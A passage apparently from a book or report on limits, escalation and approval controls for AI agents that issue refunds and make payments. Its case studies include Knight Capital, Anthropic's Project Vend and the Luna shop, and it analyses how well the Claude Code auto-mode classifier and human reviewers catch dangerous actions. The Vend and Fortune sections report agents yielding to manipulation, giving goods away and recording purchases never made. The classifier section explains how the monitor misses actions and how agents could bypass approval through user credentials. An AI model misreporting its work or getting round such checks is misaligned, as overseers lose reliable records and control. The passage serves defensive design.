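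Prices can also spiral downwards. If both sellers had multiplied by 0.9983, the price would have fallen by about 0.34% a round and halved after 204 rounds, which would take less than nine days if the programs reacted once an hour. The upward spiral probably lost the two sellers little more than a sale, because nobody buys a textbook for $23 million. A downward spiral attracts customers, and the seller loses money on each sale once the price falls below what it paid for the product. The retailer therefore needs a price floor based on that amount.

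Amazon now lets sellers set both a minimum and a maximum price, and hides an offer if the seller manually enters a price outside them, according to its *Automate pricing*. If a seller sets no maximum, the tool keeps prices from rising significantly above recent ones, according to Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* That limit would probably have stopped the fly book's price from climbing so high, but it is weaker than a fixed maximum because recent prices can also rise gradually.

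### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a program kept running after its work was done. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old feature of the router, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

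In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag in the old way and started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working count, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, resulting in 4 million trades and more than 397 million shares traded in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others it did not own. It eventually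 lost more than $10 million for each minute of the fault.

This could happen without any single child order looking unusual. The total was wrong, and nothing in the router compared outgoing orders with incoming ones.

Knight's unwanted trades began piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. The limits on some of Knight's trading groups also left out orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed, which is the same gap as in a refund ledger without reservations.

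Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring program showed positions after the trades had happened and raised no alarms. It did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and the program fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account at the opening but could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

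The staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused more incoming orders to set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure. That is probably true, but the next fault might have had a different cause. A limit on the firm's total position, connected to the router, would have reduced the loss whatever the cause, because it would have worked before anyone understood the problem.

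### Pre-trade limits and automatic halts

US law already required such a limit. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011, with an extension to November for some parts. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance, counting everything together;
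- orders outside set limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule leaves the choice of suitable figures to the broker.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. Its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied, and did not notice the difference. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013)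 described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

*Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists brokers that exempted some types of order from their price checks or set unreasonable thresholds. FINRA also criticises firms with no procedure for changing a threshold during the day. Such a change should need approval and a recorded reason, and a temporary increase should expire automatically. The retailer will have the same problem after Christmas, when returns increase and somebody raises the daily budget to $400,000. If nobody lowers it again, a fault in March can cost an extra $175,000 a day.

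A budget eventually stops faulty spending, but an automatic halt can stop it earlier by reacting to an unusual pattern. Suppose the retailer normally refunds four toasters an hour and suddenly refunds twelve. The gateway stops refunding toasters and sends further claims to staff. The gateway has to enforce the halt because a faulty agent can't be relied on to stop itself. The software must also save the halt so that restarting a server doesn't turn refunds back on. Recovering money already paid out requires a separate process.

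If the toasters really are faulty, halting their refunds makes the customers who most deserve a refund wait. If the retailer stopped all refunds instead, its staff would have to handle 2,500 extra claims a day, which would take 125 hours at three minutes each. This is a good reason to halt one product or one type of claim at a time, and to keep a full stop for cases in which the whole system is behaving strangely.

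### Claude's shop

In the best-known test of a language model with broad control over prices and stock, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in an office lunchroom in San Francisco for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked it and acted as the wholesaler. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff.

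The agent running the shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Buying many cubes and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers persuaded the agent to issue discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off although they made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

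A price floor in the checkout software would have blocked the sales below cost, no matter how persuasive the customers were. A weekly budget for discounts would have limited how much the agent gave away. The agent's instructions said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but this still allowed it to lose its entire balance.

Anthropic described the next phase in a second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had more tools. It could always see what it had paid for each item. It had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect the money before placing an order. Under its new instructions, it researched the price and delivery time before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The agent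 still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked each purchase.

Results improved, and weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes. But the models, tools and instructions changed in the same period, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these lose the full price of a sale, while a discount loses only part of it. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of its weaknesses.

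If the retailer caps refunds at $400 per customer but leaves store credit and discount codes uncapped, an agent inclined to please people can give those instead. The ledger should therefore add up everything of value that a customer receives.

Some failures in the second phase had little to do with totals. The agents were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered an employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against manipulation, and people still had to get the agents out of situations like these.

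One shop run by Anthropic, the model's developer, is weak evidence about ordinary firms. Unlike most shops, it had free help from engineers, and its customers were AI company employees who enjoyed trying to trick it. No one ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Anthropic did publish failures that reflected badly on its own product, and those are easier to trust than a success story would be.

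Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said the vending machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The company also let about 25 journalists and editors at Fortune order conference supplies from another of its agents. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. A ledger that records a purchase only when the supplier confirms it would have shown the missing items earlier.

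In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to make it profitable. The shop has lost money so far, but reports differ on how much. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) says just over $60,000 was left after about five months, while Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was down $62,000 after four. One of them may have confused the money left with the money lost. Sales came to about $20,000, roughly what the AI model cost to run. Luna priced a $25 history book at $48, which a ceiling at the list price would have prevented. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports "large unnecessary orders" in the first two weeks, which a stock budget could have limited.

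The shop's staffing problems also built up from small decisions. According to Entrepreneur, Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it. Andon Labs had a monitor that compared Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerted staff to violations, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026). Even so, the lateness went on for months, until the company prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. A simple program that counted late shifts could have alerted a person after the fifth one, even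 if Luna had forgotten the policy.

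## Sending cases to a person and carrying out only what was approved

When a limit stops a refund, the claim usually goes to an employee. Each review costs money and makes a customer wait, so the retailer has to choose which claims to review. It also has to make sure its software pays only the refund the employee approved.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the system is about to pay a claim. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of mistakes that an employee catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the retailer loses p × L on average. With one, it loses p × (1 − r) × L through mistakes the employee misses, and it also pays c. The review therefore saves money when

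p × r × L > c.

If 2% of payments are mistakes, a review costs $4 and employees catch every mistake, reviews pay for themselves on payments above $4 ÷ 0.02 = $200, which is the limit in the retailer's authority table. But real reviewers miss some mistakes. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the break-even amount rises to $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.136), or about $1,470.

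Better reviews would help more than extra ones, although a manager who learns that reviewers miss most mistakes will probably want more reviews. At that catch rate, reviewing a $300 claim costs $4 and saves 82 cents on average. If spending $8 on each review raised the catch rate to 80%, the break-even claim amount would fall to $500.

The formula assumes that the retailer loses the full amount of every wrong refund. If it can recover half the money, the $200 limit becomes $400. The formula also puts no price on delay or on refusing an honest customer. Wrongful refusals can reverse the answer, as a similar formula in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) shows. It covers a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a senior one. Leaving aside the cost of finishing the task, handing it over pays only if

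(q − b) × L > c,

where q is the chance that the senior agent is right and b the chance that the junior one is. If the retailer's system is right about 98% of claims and an employee who decides them afresh is right about 97%, no amount is large enough to justify a review.

Companies usually escalate cases because of their amount, missing evidence, irreversibility, novelty or the model's uncertainty, and each affects a term in the first formula. A larger amount raises L, and so does irreversibility, because the retailer can cancel store credit but can't easily recall a bank transfer. Missing or conflicting evidence raises p. If 10% of claims for parcels that never arrived are false, the break-even amount is only $40, so a $140 claim should go to an employee. Nobody knows p yet for a new product or a new kind of claim, so the retailer can send all such claims to staff until it has some results.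 The model's uncertainty is meant to estimate p for a single claim.

Even when p is high, review helps only if the employee can find out more than the software did. An employee who can phone the courier about a missing parcel may settle the matter, but one who sees only the same delivery scan and message as the software is guessing, and the review still costs $4.

### Whether the model's confidence is any guide

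A language model will readily output a figure for its confidence that a claim is valid. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is correct on 98% of the claims for which it reports 98%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration alone is not much use. A system that judges 98% of claims correctly could report 98% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the retailer would not learn which claims to review. The figure also has to be generally lower for the claims that the system gets wrong.

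AI agents have tended to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), language models estimated the chance that a finished coding task had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its attempts had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. These models date from late 2025, and most attempts failed because the tasks were hard, so the gap may be smaller for today's models on routine refunds. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. Stated confidence could still help to rank cases, but it needs correcting before it can be read as a probability.

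The retailer can make that correction from its own records. Suppose the model's confidence score was 99% on each of 1,000 past claims, and staff later found 40 wrong payments among them. For such claims, p should then be 4% instead of 1%, and the break-even amount falls from $400 to $100, again assuming that reviewers catch every wrong payment.

These records have a gap, because staff normally learn the truth only about the claims they review. Lykouris and Weng (2024) call this selective sampling in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Their algorithm decides which social-media posts to send to human reviewers, so it sends some mainly to learn from the answers. It allows only one such post to wait at a time, so that these posts don't take up too much of the reviewers' time. The retailer could instead have staff check a random sample of the claims the system would have paid. That would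 also show whether dishonest customers have learned about the limit and are claiming $195.

Developers may also be able to train agents to predict more accurately whether they will succeed. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent state its confidence at every step of a task and rewards the agent for confidence that matches the eventual outcome. The paper reports that training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of success or failure.

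An agent may act strangely even when it has a good estimate of accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. The prompt told the model how accurate a simple prediction had been in similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

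The researchers next told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. Under their formula, which matches the retailer's with r = 1, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 65% of cases before the prompt stated the costs, 76% once it did, and 87% when the model also reasoned for longer. After training on worked examples of the calculation, another model reached almost 100% when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up its own and scored about 84%. The calculation takes one line of ordinary code, so the retailer has little reason to leave it to a language model, though it might still need one to estimate p.

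The same experiment shows why a single overall calibration test can be misleading. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But the estimate was 38 percentage points too low for some loan decisions and 27 points too high for some decisions about toxic comments. A retailer should therefore check calibration separately for broken items, missing parcels and customers who changed their minds.

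### When claims arrive faster than staff can review them

The cost of a review also depends on how many other claims are waiting. Suppose the retailer sends 800 claims a day to six employees. At three minutes each they can review 960, so they are busy 83% of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait is proportional to

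ρ ÷ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that is taken up. This factor is 5 when ρ is 83% and 19 when it is 95%. Sending the team 112 more claims a day, an increase of 14%, would therefore nearly quadruple the wait. Waits are longer still if a few claims take much more time than the rest.

Above 100%, the backlog keeps growing. If escalated claims double after Christmas, 1,600 arrive each day and staff fall another 640 behind. After two weeks, about 9,000 claims are waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses Little's law to calculate the delay, dividing the backlog by the number of cases that reviewers clear in a day. For the retailer, the delay is more than nine days.

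*SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, therefore treats escalation rules and staffing as one decision. If reviewers are overloaded, a company can hire more of them, escalate fewer cases, or have the software refuse the action. The software should not treat a lack of response as approval. If the retailer's software paid any claim that had waited 48 hours, it would pay thousands of claims from the January backlog without review.

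Research on "learning to defer", which studies when a model should leave a decision to a person, long assumed that asking a person had a fixed cost. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) instead uses a cost that grows with the queue, because each added case delays those behind it. In its mathematical model, the best policy escalates fewer cases as the backlog grows, and more when the automated system becomes less reliable. For example, if delay raises the true cost of a review from $4 to $10, the retailer's break-even amount rises from $200 to $500. If courier scans also become unreliable and p rises from 2% to 5%, the break-even amount falls back to $200. The refund system can't raise its own $200 limit, so a manager would have to decide whether to raise it to $500.

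Social-media companies face a more extreme version of the problem. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts each, according to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng. A common method is to send reviewers every post whose estimated harm falls between two fixed values. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviewers' time, because the range doesn't depend on how busy they are or how much posts with the same estimate differ. Their rule compares the loss that a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the same problem for language models, with software that uses busy experts' delayed answers to learn when to consult them.

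A long queue can also make reviews worse. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when the queue is long, a reviewer who wants to keep total delay down should check fewer of the AI system's outputs and spend less time on each check. This is rational for the reviewer, but it lowers r when more cases need attention. The researchers also find that AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work and repairing missed errors takes less time than doing the whole job by hand.

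*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Software scored 125 actions by a coding agent and escalated the riskier ones to the reviewer. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people. But if reviewers tire in roughly this way, the safest number of escalations can be well below the maximum.

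### Approvals that later facts undermine

A claim can change between its approval and the payment. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer's AI agent that can settle claims under $5,000 by itself. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but while the payment is pending, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which needs a senior employee's approval. The agent's approval was valid when given but is no longer enough, and software that only checks for an approval on file would still pay.

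Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it affects AI agents, which read something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed in between.

At the retailer, an employee approves a $600 refund on Monday for a mirror that arrived broken. On Tuesday the customer's bank reverses the original card payment. If the refund goes out on Wednesday, the customer gets the money twice. The software could prevent this by running the refund rules again just before payment. If the order record shows the reversal, the refund would exceed what the customer has paid, and the rules would block it.

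Suppose on Tuesday the courier instead finds a photograph of the mirror standing undamaged in the customer's hall. The refund is still $600 and the employee's approval is still on file, so the payment satisfies every rule. But the employee approved it without seeing the photograph. To catch this, the software needs a record of what the approval was based on.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate an approval from an "allowance", the software's permission to go ahead. When someone approves an action, the software records every fact and rule behind the decision, including the policy version and the approver's authority. All later events go into a log that nobody can edit. If an event changes one of the recorded facts or rules, the software cancels the allowance and decides the case again, which may mean going back to the employee. A new phone number for the customer would not cancel the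 allowance. Just before payment, the program that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance still stands, and no new event may enter the log between this check and the payment. A cancelled allowance stays cancelled even if the fact returns to its old value, so if the courier withdrew the photograph, the software would still have to decide the case again.

The recorded facts have to come from the original documents, because an agent's summary may leave something out. In another of the paper's examples, a company applies for property insurance, and its documents contain three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. The agent reduces them to "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy after reading only the summary. The proposed software keeps the three exceptions as facts and stores the summary separately as the agent's own statement, so that a rule can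 compare the summary with the facts.

The researchers tested the design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a fault and 15 without. They compared it with software that checks each action only once, when the agent proposes it. In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The new design detected all 15, stopping 14 of the actions and compensating for one that had already begun, while the simpler software detected none. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the simpler software and one under the new design. The new design sent 14 of the 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five under the simpler software.

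This demonstrates only that the design works as specified. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, no live agent took part, and the comparison software could not have detected a later change. They acknowledge that rerunning the rules before payment would catch many of the same problems, as it would with the $7,200 estimate. Two of the four authors have email addresses at runctrl.ai, so they appear to work for a firm named after the kind of product they propose.

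A more informative part of the test examined which changes to a case should cancel an approval. If any change cancels it, staff have to approve the same thing again and again. In five cases full of irrelevant events, cancelling after any change triggered 74 new decisions and cancelled five good approvals, while the version that tracked only relevant facts triggered none. But the researchers had listed the relevant facts by hand. The Wednesday refund would go through if the retailer forgot to list the courier's photographs, or if the courier's email were still unread in someone's inbox.

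### Paying only what was approved

The action can also change after approval while the facts stay the same. An agent might get approval to refund $600 to one card and then send the money to another, or send it twice. A paper cited in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) calls this problem "approval laundering". *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, lets an approval cover one exact tool call, including the amount and destination. The software uses up the approval when it sends the call, even if the call then fails. Microsoft accepted a similar rule for its Agent Governance Toolkit in September 2026, as *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) notes.

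Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, set out a fuller list of checks for actions that nobody can undo. Their main example is a coding agent that wants to merge its changes into a company's software, but the checks suit a $600 refund equally well. A small program, the adapter, carries out the action only if four conditions hold:

1. The recorded steps show that the case went through the approval required on the route it took. If refunds to a new bank account need an extra approval, an ordinary one does not count.
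2. The approver decided under the version of the policy, and the state of the records, that the software fixed when it began processing the action.
3. The action is identical to the approved one. The software compares hashes, short codes computed from the content that change if anyone alters a character. If the approver changed $600 to $500, only the $500 version can go ahead.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passes separate tests for reuse or automation.

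As written, these conditions would probably not stop the insurance payment in the earlier example, because the adapter compares the approval with the records fixed at the start, and the $7,200 estimate arrived afterwards. The retailer therefore needs a way to cancel permission, as well as proof that the payment matches the approval.

Like the retailer's gateway, the adapter is useful only if the agent has no other way to pay. Before companies used agents, the person who approved a software change was usually logged in to the system that made it, so the same person could approve the change and carry it out. With an agent, a person may still be reading the proposed change while the agent already holds the password needed to make it. Bindschaedler and colleagues require that only the adapter hold this credential. They observe that popular coding tools typically run commands with access to the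 user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the approval step. One solution is a short-lived credential, which a separate program issues to the adapter for a single approved action.

### Reusing an earlier decision

Reusing a decision for later identical cases could save staff time. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy version has not changed, the new case matches the old one exactly after the software removes trivial differences such as formatting, and the earlier approver's authority is still sufficient and current. The software writes a new record that links to the original decision. A reused decision can't be the basis for another, which prevents a chain of approvals that nobody can trace to a person or an authorised rule.

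At the retailer, two customers might each report a cracked hinge on the same model of $240 cabinet. If the software compares only the product and the fault, it will reuse the first customer's approval for the second, even if the second has already reported three cracked hinges this year. If it also compares photographs and refund histories, hardly any two claims will match, so it will rarely reuse an approval.

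The researchers examined this trade-off using 271,035 public records of past decisions, which covered 33,056 code changes written by AI agents, 236,532 passages of machine translation for Wikipedia, and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant. They replayed the records, reused the earlier decision whenever a case matched an earlier one, and compared the results with people's actual decisions.

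| Records | Reviews avoided by reusing decisions | Different from the person's decision, as a share of all cases | Avoided after adding automatic rules | Different after adding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | No rule tested | No rule tested |

For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had chosen, although the software had treated the cases as identical. Either the comparison left out something that mattered, or people choose differently from one occasion to the next. The rule for translations skipped review of short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. About 63% of its decisions on the extra passages it skipped differed from the translators'. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider this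 rule unsafe. A difference may not be an error, because the records show what the translators chose but not whether the software's decision was wrong. The records did make it possible to trace the extra differences to one rule, which helps anyone who has to fix it.

The replay does not show that guarded commits work better than the approval systems companies already use, because the researchers did not compare them. The test of reuse left out the condition on reviewers' authority because the public records contained no proof of it. The replay also did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter.

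### What current products ask people to approve

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026, mostly from their public documentation. Fifteen prompted people to approve actions while the agent was working. Most of these prompts covered single commands or tool calls, but some covered larger units. Devin, a coding agent, presented its plan first and its finished code changes later. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prompted people when it needed wider permissions.

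The products also differed in how much they showed when asking for approval. By default, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asked for permission with almost no context, as did ChatGPT when it called outside services. Many coding tools displayed the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people won't. Comparisons of a file before and after a change gave much more information, but requests to run a single command, the most common kind, rarely included anything similar.

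Many products let the user click "always allow" to avoid repeated questions. Each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking, and few products show users how much they have already allowed. A retailer's employee who clicked it on a $600 refund would in effect be changing the authority table.

As of April, Wang and colleagues had found no product that requested approval only for actions it classified as risky, although a research prototype had done so successfully. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in its coding tool, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers. A second model reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The tool goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

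According to Anthropic, before the change users rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. This suggests that people engage more when they can see everything they are approving, although the figures don't measure how well people catch mistakes, because most single actions are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with. To let an employee see the whole decision, the retailer asks them to approve a complete refund, on a screen that its software fills from the original records. The screen shows the amount, the destination, the customer's message and photographs, and any conflicting evidence, with the agent's summary below them and labelled as such.

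## How many errors human supervisors catch

The retailer's approval screen gives an employee everything needed to decide on a $600 refund, but it helps only if the employee notices when something is wrong. It is hard to tell how often that happens in ordinary work, because a bad refund that an employee approves looks like any other payment and nobody counts it as a miss. Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting a mistake and recording who stops it.

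### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which an agent kept asking for permission to run commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

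People stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, a second AI model, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. But part of it may be because the testers who click through fastest reach the fiftieth request soonest, and they were perhaps careless from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because people who met the command early still missed it about five times in six. That is a lower catch rate than in the simulation by Turan described earlier, where the imaginary reviewer never fell below 20% however tired.

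Companies often keep human approval as a second line of defence behind software, but in the study it added little. The automated reviewer blocked all but six of the commands that the testers stopped, and it also blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the automated reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%.

People in the study probably caught fewer errors than they would at their own jobs, because the code wasn't theirs and destroying the test environment would have had no consequences for them. But it helped that they knew they were being evaluated and that the command was clearly dangerous. A wrong refund usually looks normal until someone compares the photograph with the order, so the catch rate for alarming commands is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate for refunds.

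Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result to justify a change it was making. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these objections to eliminate, but a company should measure how many errors its own staff catch before using 13.6% in a calculation about refunds.

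Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which the user approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among those that used the automated reviewer, 2.4% did. But users chose the method themselves, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

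### Approval rates and catch rates

Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual requests, but neither rate shows how many mistakes they catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. The users' actual approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't show whether they review requests carefully.

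A plan also gives people more to disagree with, so a researcher comparing reviews of plans with reviews of single requests would have to plant the same mistake in both. Anthropic planted it only in single requests.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered every command, and many covered whole programming languages such as Python, which allows nearly as much. Sixty-two percent of users had turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. For many people, then, the automated reviewer was added where there had been no review. A retailer's staff will probably look for similar ways around an approval screen that annoys them.

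### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can review the change later. A language model classifies all other actions in up to two stages. The first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage works through the same material step by step and makes the final decision.

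The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't get an action approved by claiming "the user already agreed to this", and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier that material as well made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions. But without it, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the agent may have read it in a record or made it up.

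Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 from real work | Overstepping actions missed, of 52 from real work | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users about 810 false alarms in these 10,000 actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those actions.

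In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and both the agent and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. The same mistake could easily happen with refunds if an employee told the agent to "sort this customer out" and the software treated that as approval for $600. Anthropic found no wording of the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without unacceptable drawbacks. Tying each approval to one exact payment avoids the problem.

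The classifier has improved since then. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% is not an updated version of the earlier 17% figure.

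Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people catch more errors when they choose to examine one important change than when they answer their fiftieth request of the afternoon. They probably do, but the study didn't include reviews of single changes that people had chosen to examine, so it doesn't show how much better those reviews are.

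### From approving to watching

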